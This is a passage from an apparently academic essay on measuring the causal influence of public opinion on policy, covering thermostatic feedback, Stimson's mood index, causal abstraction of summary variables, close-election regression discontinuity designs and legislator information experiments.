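The next example has the opposite problem. Each year a president wants to raise or cut defence spending by $10 billion and makes speeches that move net public support for higher spending 5 points in the same direction. Other events move it 5 points up or down. Congress makes $6 billion of the change the president wants whatever the public thinks. It also adds $0.2 billion to spending for each point of net support, or subtracts $0.2 billion for each point of net opposition.

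| President wants ($ billion) | Effect of speeches (points) | Effect of other events (points) | Net support | Change in spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +5 | +5 | +10 | +8 |
| +10 | +5 | −5 | 0 | +6 |
| −10 | −5 | +5 | 0 | −6 |
| −10 | −5 | −5 | −10 | −8 |

A line through these four cases has a slope of $0.8 billion per point, four times the public's real effect. Opinion moved before the budget, but that doesn't correct the estimate, because the president's position changed before either. Comparing only years in which the president wanted the same budget gives the correct answer, $0.2 billion. Comparing years in which the same party held the White House would be a poor substitute, since presidents of one party can want very different budgets.

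Holmberg (1997), in *Dynamic Opinion Representation*, criticised Stimson and colleagues for asking only how opinion affects policy. Some evidence suggests that leaders influence opinion about defence. Conetta and Knight (1998), in *Wanting Leadership*, reported that support for higher spending rose somewhat after President Clinton called in 1994 for no further cuts. They also cited surveys in which a solid majority would have backed fairly deep cuts if the president and Congress had proposed them. But the rise after 1994 is weak evidence of leadership, because a thermostatic public would also want more spending after several years of cuts.

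Wlezien's negative β₁ counts against one simple kind of leadership, in which raising the budget persuades people that defence needs still more money. But a president could still persuade the public to support a larger budget before the vote, get it through Congress and then see demand for more spending fall, all within a year.

Better evidence comes from cases where Congress and the president disagree. According to Wlezien and Soroka, Wlezien's *Dynamics of Representation* (1996) showed that Congress altered presidents' proposals to reflect changes in public opinion more closely. If the public simply followed the president's views, public opinion could not easily explain why Congress departed from the president's plan.

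Feedback can also make a powerless public look influential without any help from leaders. Suppose people always want to spend $300 billion, and Congress tosses a coin each year between $290 billion and $310 billion. After a $310 billion budget, people want $10 billion less, and the next budget is on average $10 billion lower. The reverse happens after a $290 billion budget. The estimated γ is exactly 1, which looks like perfect responsiveness even though Congress ignores public opinion. Real defence budgets change more gradually, so the error would be smaller, but it still affects any budget that tends to return to its usual level for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

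The obvious remedy is to look for changes in preferences that policy did not cause. The Soviet threat changed how much Americans wanted to spend, but members of Congress followed the same news, so it was a confounder like the town's harsh winters. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, instead studied how members of the House responded to opinion in their districts on the 1982 defence budget. Public demand for more spending was unusually strong at the time, and the budget began a 40 per cent real increase over President Reagan's first five years. Comparing districts in a single year holds the president and the Soviet threat constant, but districts can still differ in other ways, such as how many jobs depend on military contracts.

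Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist, reasonably argue that it can be healthy in a democracy for policy to influence preferences, since people should be able to change their minds when they learn something. The public's effect on spending in the table is $0.2 billion per point whether the president's speeches were informative or misleading.

### Immigration, crime and space

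American opinion on immigration offers a more recent test. In 2020, Gallup found that 28 per cent of Americans wanted less immigration. By 2024, after several years of high numbers of crossings at the Mexican border, 55 per cent did. In 2025, after the Trump administration had restricted entry and crossings had dropped sharply, the figure fell to 30 per cent. The drop was steepest among Republicans, from 88 to 48 per cent, which seems more likely to reflect satisfaction with the change than opposition to Trump.

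This is roughly how a thermostat would behave, but the preferred level may have changed too. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who called immigration a good thing for the country rose from 64 to 79 per cent. That question wasn't about changing the current level, so a thermostat with a fixed setting wouldn't explain the rise. The polls also don't show how much the demand for less immigration contributed to Trump's victory in 2024, which we would need to know to measure its effect on policy.

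Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, doubt that most people know much about budgets. They think people infer spending from which party holds the White House. Suppose a third of the public want more spending than either party provides, a third want less than either provides, and a third want a level in between. Under the party that spends more, only the first third want an increase. Under the other party, two-thirds do, although nobody's preferred level has changed.

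They tested this on decades of American polls by measuring whether opinion moved away from the president's party. It did on 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, though only about half of those results were statistically significant. Defence had the largest average movement, 2.4 points a year. On ten issues where the parties usually offer similar policies, including crime, Social Security and space, they found no reliable movement of this kind. Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people grew over the long run, whichever party was in office.

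This test can't show that people ignore spending on crime or space. If both parties spend about the same on space, even well-informed people would have no reason to react to a change of president. Wlezien's results are more informative because he compared opinion with appropriations, and he also found little or no reliable reaction for crime, foreign aid and space. For defence, he reported that the reaction to appropriations was not simply a reaction to the president's party. But the two are hard to separate in his data because the presidency changed party only once in those 15 years.

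If Coggins and colleagues are right, R is the gap between what people want and what they assume they are getting. A government could then reduce the demand for change by altering its reputation, even if the budget stayed the same.

### Measuring influence inside a loop

The average causal effect is the measure best suited to feedback. We set the preferred level of spending from outside, let polls and politicians react as they normally would, and record policy after a stated number of years. We don't need to remove the feedback, because it is part of how preferences affect policy. Reporting the effect after one, four and ten years would also show whether a government is slow to respond or ignores the public.

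Information flow from preferences to later policy also works if nothing else is held fixed, but it can fail to show how far policy has moved. Suppose people are equally likely to want $10 billion more or no change, and Congress closes half the gap each year. The flow is already 1 bit after the first year, and it stays at 1 bit as the increase people wanted approaches the full $10 billion. Holding the previous year's budget fixed makes the measure worse, because it leaves out the effect that earlier preferences have on this year's budget through last year's.

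Causal strength has a different weakness. It can understate effects that build up over time. If we cut the arrow from polls to the budget, as we did for the town's roads, then over twenty years the budget might drift far from what people wanted. But causal strength would only add up twenty one-year effects, each computed as though the earlier budgets had not drifted. If Congress normally kept the gap small, and other pressures on the budget were large, each of those effects would be small.

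The slope of policy on relative preferences is the easiest measure to calculate but the least reliable, since it came out both too high and too low in the examples above. *Positive Returns and Equilibrium* (Breznau 2017) proposes modelling the effect of opinion on policy and the effect of policy on opinion together, which most earlier researchers had not done. This is an improvement, but it still requires something that affects policy only by changing what people want.

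## The policy mood index: one variable for millions of preferences

Public policy mood is the liberal-to-conservative index that Stimson and colleagues compared with the federal government's actions. It reduces public opinion to a single number for each year. But very different changes in the preferences of millions of people could raise that number by one point, and those changes may not all have the same effect on policy.

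### How Stimson calculates mood

Pollsters seldom ask the same question every year. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) uses 154 questions to cover 1952 to 2016. A table with a row for each question and a column for each year would have 10,010 cells, about two-thirds of them empty. The usual statistical methods for finding a common trend need a full table.

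Stimson's solution is to compare each question only with its own results in other years. In his illustration, a poll's score is the number of liberal answers as a percentage of all liberal and conservative answers. Suppose a question on health insurance scored 50 in 2016 and 46 in 2015. The ratio is 0.92, so if 2016 is set at 100, this question puts 2015 at 92. Averaging over all the questions that pollsters asked in both years gives an estimate for 2015, and the method works backwards from there to 1952. It then repeats the process forwards and averages the two series. Questions that follow the common trend closely get more weight, and smoothing removes some of the sampling error. The last step restores the original scale, so a mood of 60 means the typical question gets 60 per cent liberal answers.

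The index's arithmetic is sound. When Stimson tested it on five artificial questions, built from a made-up trend plus sampling error, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with that trend. But the index discards a lot of information about people's preferences.

If 30 per cent of people give a liberal answer, 20 per cent a conservative one and the rest are neutral, the score is 60, the same as for a public split 60 to 40 with nobody neutral. The index doesn't record how strongly people feel, how far apart they are or which people changed their minds. *Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) offers an alternative method that estimates the spread of opinion as well as its centre.

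The index also discards most of what is particular to each issue. Across varied policy questions, the common trend typically explains a little under 40 percent of the variation. The rest is sampling error and opinion about particular issues. Adding a second number might not help much, because Stimson (2012) found in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood* that economic and cultural mood are very highly correlated.

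Many of the questions also ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now, so mood partly measures relative preferences, which can change when policy changes. An index by Caughey and Warshaw leaves out such questions, and Stimson reports that it correlates at 0.78 with mood for 1992 to 2012.

### Setting a total without setting its parts

Cholesterol researchers had a similar problem. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the difficulty with invented risks:

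| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, the average risk is 48 per cent. If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 10 per cent or 80 per cent, depending on how the doctor does it, so the same instruction could help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would produce a single clear result for whichever diet or drug the researchers used. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), real diet experiments reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol for this reason.

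If the risk of heart disease instead depends only on the total, a medium total carries a 30 per cent risk however the patient reached it. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on another disease that only HDL causes. A summary variable can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

The same thing can happen with opinion. Suppose 900 residents each rate a plan for night buses from 0 to 100, where a rating above 50 means they are in favour. Average support is 50, and either of two campaigns could raise it to 60. One would turn 600 mild opponents into mild supporters. The other would make the 300 existing mild supporters passionate.

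| | Rating of 600 residents | Rating of 300 residents | Average | Residents in favour | Residents rating it 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 60 | 50 | 300 | 0 |
| After the broad campaign | 60 | 60 | 60 | 900 | 0 |
| After the intense campaign | 45 | 90 | 60 | 300 | 300 |

If the town holds a referendum, the buses run after the broad campaign but not after the intense one. Suppose instead that the council decides, and approves the plan only if at least 100 supporters attend a public hearing. If people attend only when they rate the plan at 80 or more, the buses run only after the intense campaign. So under either system, the effect of raising average support from 50 to 60 depends on which campaign raised it. Using another summary doesn't necessarily solve this. An index that counts the people on each side, as mood does, would rise from 33 to 100 after the broad campaign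 and stay at 33 after the intense one, so it would suit the referendum but not the hearing.

### When a summary is a sound cause

A summary variable is a sound causal abstraction if every way of producing a given value of it has the same effect on the outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues made this precise by comparing two calculations. In the first, we intervene on the detailed variables, let the system run and summarise the result. In the second, we translate the intervention into the summary's terms and run a simpler model that contains only summaries. If the two calculations give the same probabilities for every intervention we allow, the simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one.

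They also proved when an average is a sound cause. Suppose a town's only residents are a teacher and a shopkeeper. For each extra dollar the teacher wants spent, the council spends 30 cents more on schools and 10 cents more on roads. For each extra dollar the shopkeeper wants spent, it spends 40 cents more on roads. Each resident moves the total by 40 cents per dollar, so if their average wish rises by $1, total spending rises by 80 cents, regardless of whose wishes changed. In a linear model like this one, the average wish is a sound cause of total (or average) spending if everyone has the same influence on the total. School spending, however, could rise by anything from nothing to 60 cents if neither resident comes to want less, so the average wish isn't a sound cause of it.

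Whether a summary can replace individual votes depends on which interventions we allow. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33 who respond to two campaign advertisements. We can replace the voters with three group totals if the only interventions are running the advertisements or not. If we could also change one person's vote directly, it would be unclear which intervention on the group totals matched that change. Beckers and Halpern think the original definition of abstraction is too loose, because a convenient choice of probabilities or interventions can hide important differences. Under their stricter definitions, the summary determines what an intervention on it means, and the strictest ones consider all potential interventions.

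The total number of "yes" votes is a sound cause of a referendum result, since any 50 of the 99 voters are enough. But suppose each group of 33 is a district that elects one councillor. A party with 51 votes wins all three seats if it has 17 in each district, but only one seat if it has 33 in one district and 9 in each of the others. So whether total support is a sound summary depends partly on the electoral system.

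For opinion, it makes sense to count the changes of mind that could plausibly occur, as with the list of wishes used to measure specificity. The strictest definitions are too demanding because they also count changes that would never happen, while a definition that counts only the changes a particular model includes is not demanding enough.

### Confounding from adding things up

Few real summaries will meet the definition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended it to summaries that fit only roughly. But measuring the fit requires deciding how much weight to give each detailed intervention, and Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, doubt that people could agree on the weights. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that for many everyday summaries it is hard to find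 even a weak condition of this sort that is valid.

Zhu and colleagues instead give each intervention on a summary a recipe for how the parts change when we set the total. They show that the choice of recipe can determine whether a relationship looks confounded. Their example is about sales in two shops, but it also works for a council. Suppose the council spends $5,000 more on buses for each homeowner who wants a better service, and $1,000 more for each tenant who does. If the number of supporters varies independently in the two groups, and by similar amounts, each extra supporter in the town's records goes with an extra $3,000 of spending on average.

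A campaign then wins over tenants only, and each new supporter adds $1,000, a third of what the records suggested. The gap appears because the campaign changed the total number of supporters in a different way from the ups and downs of earlier years. An analyst who knew only the total might suspect a hidden common cause of opinion and spending, like the town's harsh winters, but there is none. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues show that a relationship that is confounded in detail can look unconfounded in summary, if changes in the total are divided among the groups in the right way.

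They suggest a default "natural" recipe, which keeps the mix of details that usually goes with each value of the summary. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, 73 per cent of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL, so naturally setting the total to medium gives a risk of 61 per cent. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, we can calculate the natural effect directly from the records. But it describes only changes that preserve the usual mix, and a campaign aimed at tenants, a factory closure or a new television channel changes that mix.

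Better data won't remove the ambiguity, even if researchers find an instrument, meaning something that affects policy only by changing what people want. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) show that when the cause is a summary, the estimate depends on which of its parts the instrument changes. An advertisement that wins over equal numbers of homeowners and tenants would give an estimate of $3,000 per supporter, while one that wins over nine tenants for every homeowner would give $1,400. Each estimate is correct for its own mix of people, but neither is the single effect of public support. Tsao and colleagues argue that any causal claim about a summary depends on an assumption about how its parts are changed, even if nobody states it.

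### Can a coarser description be better?

More detail is not always better. Woodward, who described what makes a cause specific, also argued that a good description of a cause should be proportional to its effect, including the details that make a difference and leaving out the rest. Philosophers often illustrate this with a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet square. "The square was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "the square was coloured" is too broad.

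Philosophers including Griffiths have used information theory to quantify proportionality. If the square is equally likely to be scarlet, crimson, blue or green, its colour has 2 bits of entropy but provides only 1 bit of information about whether the pigeon pecks. Recording only "red" or "not red" halves the entropy without losing any of that information, so the one-to-one score that Calcott and Bourrat debated rises from 0.5 to 1.

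If a referendum decides on the night buses, the proportional description is whether most residents are in favour. If the council goes by the hearing, it is whether at least 100 feel strongly. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds its summaries similarly, by grouping detailed states that have the same effect. Stimson's method instead builds mood from what the survey questions have in common, which isn't necessarily what legislators respond to.

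The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further, claiming that a coarser description can carry more causal information than the detailed one. He calls this causal emergence. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between cause and effect when we set every state of the cause equally often. Suppose residents want a bypass, a roundabout, traffic lights or a footbridge. If they want the bypass, the council builds it, and if they want one of the three smaller projects, the council builds one of those three at random. The effective information from wishes to projects is 0.81 bits. If we record only "bypass" or "something smaller" for both wishes and projects, the effective information rises to 1 bit.

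The extra information comes from a change in the weights. With four wishes set equally often, residents want the bypass a quarter of the time, and with two they want it half the time. If we also give the bypass a weight of one half in the detailed description, that description yields exactly 1 bit too. Merging states cannot increase mutual information if the weights stay the same. Hoel is right that the coarse description removes noise, and it shows that the council reliably follows one distinction. But people who asked for traffic lights and got a footbridge would be unlikely to accept the perfect score as evidence of their influence, because it comes from ignoring the choice they cared about.

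### Disagreement behind the average

Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, makes a similar complaint about research that gives each voter and politician an ideology score. With five voters and five issues, each voter might take the liberal side on three issues, and each issue might have a liberal majority of three to two. A legislator who always voted with the majority would score 100 per cent liberal, while every voter would score 60 per cent, so the legislator would look like an extremist. To look representative on this scale, the legislator would have to vote against the majority on two issues, no matter which two.

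Broockman found good evidence that people hold lasting views on particular issues that a single score misses. Defenders of these scores say that people do have a general ideology, and that survey answers look inconsistent because they contain a lot of error. If so, two answers on the same issue should be about as weakly correlated as answers on two different issues. When Broockman asked 515 people about the same twelve issues twice, the average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different ones.

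Broockman lists work by Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson among the research that takes this approach, but his criticism is less damaging to mood than to individual scores, because his evidence is about how people differ from one another and mood tracks how the public changes over time. People with thoroughly mixed views could all become slightly more liberal in the same year, and mood would capture that shift.

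The criticism still limits what mood can show about influence. Suppose people come to want more health spending but no other change, and Congress responds with a clean air law. Mood and policy have both become more liberal, so an analyst comparing the two would count this as responsiveness, even though people didn't get the health spending they wanted. Researchers have to compare opinion and policy issue by issue to catch such cases. Stimson and Coggins, in *Policy Moods*, make this easier by splitting the mood database of nearly 400 questions into separate series, and Coggins and colleagues analysed 66 of them.

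### Testing a summary

A practical way to check a summary is to ask how much its effect varies across the different ways of reaching the same value. In a linear model, this takes only a short calculation, which follows from Tsao and colleagues' formula:

effect of raising the summary by 1 = Σ wⱼ (βⱼ / αⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the weight of part j in the summary, βⱼ is that part's effect on the outcome, and wⱼ is the share of the summary's rise that comes from it. If no part falls, the effect lies between the smallest and largest values of βⱼ / αⱼ. For homeowners and tenants, that is between $1,000 and $5,000 per supporter. If the two values were equal, the range would be a single value and the summary would be sound. If some people change their minds in the opposite direction, the effect can be outside the range. For example, gaining two homeowners and losing one tenant adds one supporter overall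 but raises spending by $9,000.

We can also run the test in bits. We set the details by intervention and measure how much information they add about the outcome once we know the summary. If the summary is sound, they add zero bits. In the referendum on night buses, once we know that average support is 60, the details still add one full bit if the broad and intense campaigns are equally likely.

The test changes what we can conclude from the invented table of policies in the discussion of Gilens's data, which two accounts fitted equally well. In the first account, the poor and the affluent have the same influence. If each group makes up half the public, a one-point rise in average support then raises the adoption rate by 0.3 points, whoever changed their mind. In the second account, the same rise raises the adoption rate by 1.1 points if it comes entirely from the affluent and lowers it by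 0.5 points if it comes entirely from the poor, so the 0.3 figure is correct only when support rises equally in both groups.

To apply the test to mood, researchers would check whether a one-point rise leads to the same number of liberal laws when it comes from opinion on health as when it comes from opinion on civil rights. The estimates would be rough because the 65 years of data contain only a few large swings. Researchers who can't make these estimates could still report which issues and groups produced the swings they studied.

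## Close elections and a mailing to legislators: finding the effect of voters' preferences

Even with long records of opinion and policy, something else may have changed both. A randomised experiment would rule that out. Researchers would change what residents of randomly chosen districts want and see what the politicians did.

Researchers can't randomise what a district wants, partly because they have no reliable way to set it. They can randomise attempts to persuade people, such as advertisements. But a campaign large enough to change a district's opinion will also reach its representative, who may respond to the campaign rather than to the voters. It will also persuade some kinds of people more than others, so its results will be ambiguous in the same way as those of the campaign among homeowners and tenants. And for a national policy, there is no second population to use as a comparison.

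Politicians also change what voters want. Broockman and Butler, in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with state legislators who sent their constituents letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, and voters often adopted it. So when a legislator and a district agree, it may be because the legislator influenced the voters.

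Researchers have therefore looked for chance variation in things closely related to preferences: who wins an election, what legislators know about public opinion, and who is able to vote, which changed in Brazil when voting machines were introduced.

### Narrowly won seats

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies*, distinguished two ways voters could influence the US House of Representatives. Voters affect policies if candidates move towards what the district wants because they fear losing. They elect policies if each candidate has fixed positions and voters can only choose between them. The second may happen because a candidate who promises moderation has little reason to keep the promise after winning, and if voters expect that, the promise gains no votes.

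To separate the two, Lee and colleagues imagine tossing a coin to decide every House race in 1992 and letting later elections run as usual. On average, the districts that went to Democrats would have the same kinds of voters and candidates as the districts that went to Republicans. But in 1994 the Democratic candidate would be stronger where the party already held the seat, because incumbents have an advantage. If weak candidates moderate their positions, Democrats who took seats from Republicans in 1994 should vote more conservatively than Democrats who won seats their party already held.

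Close elections can stand in for a coin toss. When a candidate wins by a handful of votes, luck, such as who happened to turn out that day, probably decided the race. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a threshold, here 50 per cent of the vote. If everything else changes smoothly around that threshold, a sudden jump in outcomes there must come from who won.

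Lee and colleagues measured how members voted with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that picks about 20 important votes in each Congress. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more liberal record. Between 1946 and 1995, there were 915 usable races in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. Their decomposition is:

γ = π₁(Pᴰ − Pᴿ) + π₀(P\*ᴰ − P\*ᴿ)

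Here γ is the total effect of a narrow Democratic win on the score of whoever represents the district after the next election. The first term is the elect component. It multiplies π₁, the gap between how a Democrat and a Republican would vote in the same district, by how much holding the seat raises the Democrats' chance of winning next time. The second term is the affect component, in which P\* is the Democrats' underlying popularity and π₀ is how far candidates' positions move with it. Nobody can observe P\*, but γ, π₁ and the rise in the Democrats' chance of winning are measurable, so subtracting the elect component from γ gives the affect component.

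| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on the score after the next election | 21.2 | 1.9 |
| Gap between the parties | 47.6 | 1.3 |
| Rise in the chance of winning the next election | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Elect component (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Affect component | −1.6 | 2.0 |

The elect component accounts for the whole effect. With that standard error, the affect component could plausibly be anywhere from −5.6 to 2.3 points, so at most about a tenth of the total comes from candidates adjusting to their chances of winning. Two districts with nearly the same voters get representatives whose scores are almost 48 points apart because a few more people turned out for one side.

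### Was it really like a coin toss?

The main assumption is that luck decides close races. If one party were better at winning recounts, for example, the districts on either side of the threshold could differ. Lee and colleagues found that the districts on both sides were similar in most characteristics, such as income and education. The share of black residents differed significantly when they fitted a curve to all districts, but the difference was no longer significant once they left out the most lopsided races.

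They also checked how the districts' representatives had voted before the close election, when its result could not have affected those votes. The gap was 3.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6. That isn't statistically significant, but the test is imprecise, since a real gap of 14 points would also fit the data. Adjusting for the districts' characteristics left the main estimates almost unchanged, which is more reassuring.

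The decomposition also assumes that the gap between the parties is the same everywhere, although Democrats and Republicans in Alabama may be closer together than those in Massachusetts. To relax this assumption, Lee and colleagues compared two groups of seats: the 24 per cent of narrowly lost seats that Democrats won back at the next election, and the 24 per cent of narrowly won seats where Democrats did best at that election. In both groups, the Democrat would probably have won whichever party held the seat, so only the candidate's electoral strength should differ. The Democrats elected in the two groups voted almost identically, and so did the Republicans in the matching groups. But the members who had won seats back were all newcomers, while about nine in ten of the others had served the previous term, so the comparison mixes experience with electoral strength.

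The result also held for a score based on nearly all recorded votes, for how often members voted with the Democratic leader, and for ratings from a range of liberal and conservative groups, so it doesn't depend on one organisation's choice of votes. Button's *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies'* repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and tested for a suspicious pile-up of races just on one side of the threshold. The results were the same, according to *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

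### Influence that close elections can't reveal

The arithmetic is convincing, but the word "affect" can easily suggest more than the design shows. The design works because voters' preferences are the same on both sides of the threshold, so it can't show directly what would happen if those preferences changed.

Suppose the voters in a district become 10 points more liberal on the scale, and both parties respond by nominating candidates who are 10 points more liberal, whatever their chances of winning. Voters would have a great deal of influence over policy, but the affect component would be zero, because it measures only how candidates' positions vary with their chances of winning. Lee and colleagues take candidates' views as given and acknowledge that we can learn little from their findings about how well members represent their districts. Primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidate,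 could make candidates more representative without changing these estimates.

The estimates can be used to calculate how much voters' opinions affect the expected score by changing who wins. If a change of opinion raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected score rises by 0.2 × 47.6, or about 9.5 points. In a district that one party always wins by 40 percentage points, the same change of opinion may have no effect by this route. The estimate of 47.6 also comes from close races, which made up only about 40 of the 435 seats in a typical election year.

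Evidence from state legislatures fits the idea that electoral pressure has little effect. In a draft of the study of laws that went to a referendum, Matsusaka found no reliable connection between competitive elections and how often legislators voted with their district's majority. However, he had nothing close to random assignment, and competitive districts differ from safe ones in many ways. For example, their majorities are often small and therefore harder to identify.

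### A survey for half a legislature

A legislator who wants to follow voters' preferences may not know what those preferences are. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Researchers can correct such mistakes for randomly chosen legislators, which is much easier than changing what voters want.

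Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, ran an experiment with the New Mexico legislature. (This is Daniel Butler, not the Matthew Butler who worked on close elections.) Before a special session in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their district.

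If the surveys' respondents were spread evenly over the state House's 70 districts, each district would have about 153, giving a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a legislator that most voters like a proposal, but not to distinguish 52 per cent support from 56.

The effect of such a mailing can disappear if researchers look only at how many legislators vote yes. In this invented legislature, half of the districts oppose a proposal and half favour it:

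| Legislators voting yes | District opposed | District in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Without survey results | 50% | 70% |
| With survey results | 30% | 90% |

The proposal gets 60 per cent of votes in both rows, so the mailing had no average effect on support. But it raised support by 20 points in one kind of district and lowered it by 20 in the other. The difference between them therefore grew from 20 points to 60, and because the mailing was randomly assigned, we can attribute the extra 40 points to it.

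The experiment doesn't allow us to attribute the original 20 points to voters. Butler and Nickerson randomly chose which legislators received a report, but its contents depended on the views of each district's residents. Districts that favour a proposal may have legislators who would have favoured it anyway. Even among legislators who received the report, the 60-point difference is partly a comparison between different kinds of districts.

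A large effect of information means that legislators are willing to follow opinion, but also that opinion was not reaching them without the mailing. Butler and Nickerson similarly conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally manage to be. If legislators already knew exactly what their voters wanted and always did it, the mailing would have no effect. So the experiment measures how much influence voters could gain from better information, and is much weaker evidence of how much they already have.

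Part of the effect may have come from pressure rather than from learning what voters wanted. A legislator who receives a survey may think that somebody is watching the vote and will publicise the results.

### Later tests of the same idea

Legislators who received the results might have passed them on to legislators who hadn't. The comparison would then understate the effect, since both halves would know something about voters' opinions. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) reanalysed the data on the assumption that information travels between legislators with similar ideologies, and the total effect seemed to be twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. In 2016 Coppock corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected analysis gave too little evidence to conclude that information had spread, but Butler and Nickerson's original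 finding was unaffected.

A larger attempt to inform politicians had much less success. In two field experiments, Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at accurate data on their constituents' opinions. In the first experiment 11 per cent took up the offer, and in the second 2.3 per cent did. Those who looked did not judge their constituents' opinions any more accurately afterwards.

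So few legislators looked at the data that the invitation could hardly have had much effect on average. Even if looking had reduced a legislator's typical error by 10 points, the average error among everyone invited would have fallen by only 1.1 points in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second. Kalla and Porter also measured what legislators believed rather than how they voted, so their results don't contradict those from New Mexico, where legislators got figures on proposals they were about to vote on. But the results count against the hope that publishing good polls is enough to make politicians responsive.

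Correcting a belief may also leave a politician's opinions unchanged. The Niskanen Center, in an interview page on how elites misperceive the public, reports the political scientist Adam Thal's finding that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that learning the truth did not change the politicians' views. But this information was about constituents' circumstances, and a legislator could reasonably treat information about their wishes differently.

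### Eight decades of state policy

Public opinion may take decades to change policy, longer than a special session of a few days or a two-year term in the House. Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed the American states from 1936 to 2014. They found that the more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social issues but also on economic ones. Large changes in policy came from many small steps over many years. Policy also became more responsive to public opinion over time.

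An experiment on one vote could easily miss a response like this, because each step might be too small to detect. Caughey and Warshaw also measured an outcome closer to what we want to know about, the policies that states adopted. Lee and colleagues and Butler and Nickerson measured how individual legislators voted, but a legislator who switches sides on a bill that passes by 20 votes does not change the law.

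This approach gives less control over other causes. Following many states for many years lets researchers compare each state with its own past and with other states in the same year. These comparisons can account for lasting differences between states and for events that affect them all, such as a national recession, but not for a change in one state that affects both opinion and policy there. If a state's largest factories close, for instance, its residents may want more generous benefits while its government is already under pressure to provide them. Knowing that opinion moved first doesn't solve the problem, as the example of the president's speeches on defence showed.

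Caughey and Warshaw also conclude that much of the response came from officials adapting while in office, since changes in which party governed seemed to explain only a fraction of it. This can be true alongside Lee and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because politicians might follow opinion over the years without adjusting to their chances in the next election.

The inference that officials adapt to opinion is less well supported than the finding that policy follows opinion. If voters or party members replace a conservative Democrat with a liberal one, in a primary or after a retirement, policy can change even though party control stays the same and no official has adapted. To separate adaptation from replacement, researchers would need to follow individual politicians as opinion changes.

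Institutions such as direct democracy and campaign finance rules did not seem to make states more or less responsive. This may be because states choose their own institutions, often based on how well their existing ones work. A state might adopt direct democracy because its legislature ignores people, and then look no more responsive than a state that never needed it.

### How an experiment could measure specificity

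None of these designs shows how finely voters can control policy. A close election has only two possible results, a Democratic or a Republican win, so knowing the result can give at most one bit of information about anything that follows. It gives only about 0.19 bits about the next election, because Democrats won about three in four of the seats they had narrowly won last time and about one in four of those they had narrowly lost. The New Mexico experiment likewise randomized only whether a legislator got a report. Caughey and Warshaw's slope relates gradual changes in opinion to gradual changes in policy, but measuring specificity requires setting opinion by intervention and observing the full range of outcomes at each level.

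An experiment could come closer by randomising what the reports contain. Suppose researchers tell legislators that 35, 45, 55 or 65 per cent of their voters want more spending on roads, with each figure equally likely, and then record what each legislator proposes. The results might look like this:

| Reported support | Cut | Freeze | Small rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
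| 45% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 65% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

Proposals have an entropy of 2 bits overall, and 1.36 bits remain once we know which figure a legislator received. The specificity is the difference, 0.64 bits.

Blunter legislators might propose only cuts or large rises. If 80 per cent of them propose a cut when reported support is below half, and 80 per cent propose a large rise when it is above half, their specificity is 0.28 bits. If the researchers had recorded only whether each legislator proposed a rise, this group and the earlier one would both have scored 0.28 bits, so an experiment with a yes-or-no vote as its outcome could not have distinguished them.

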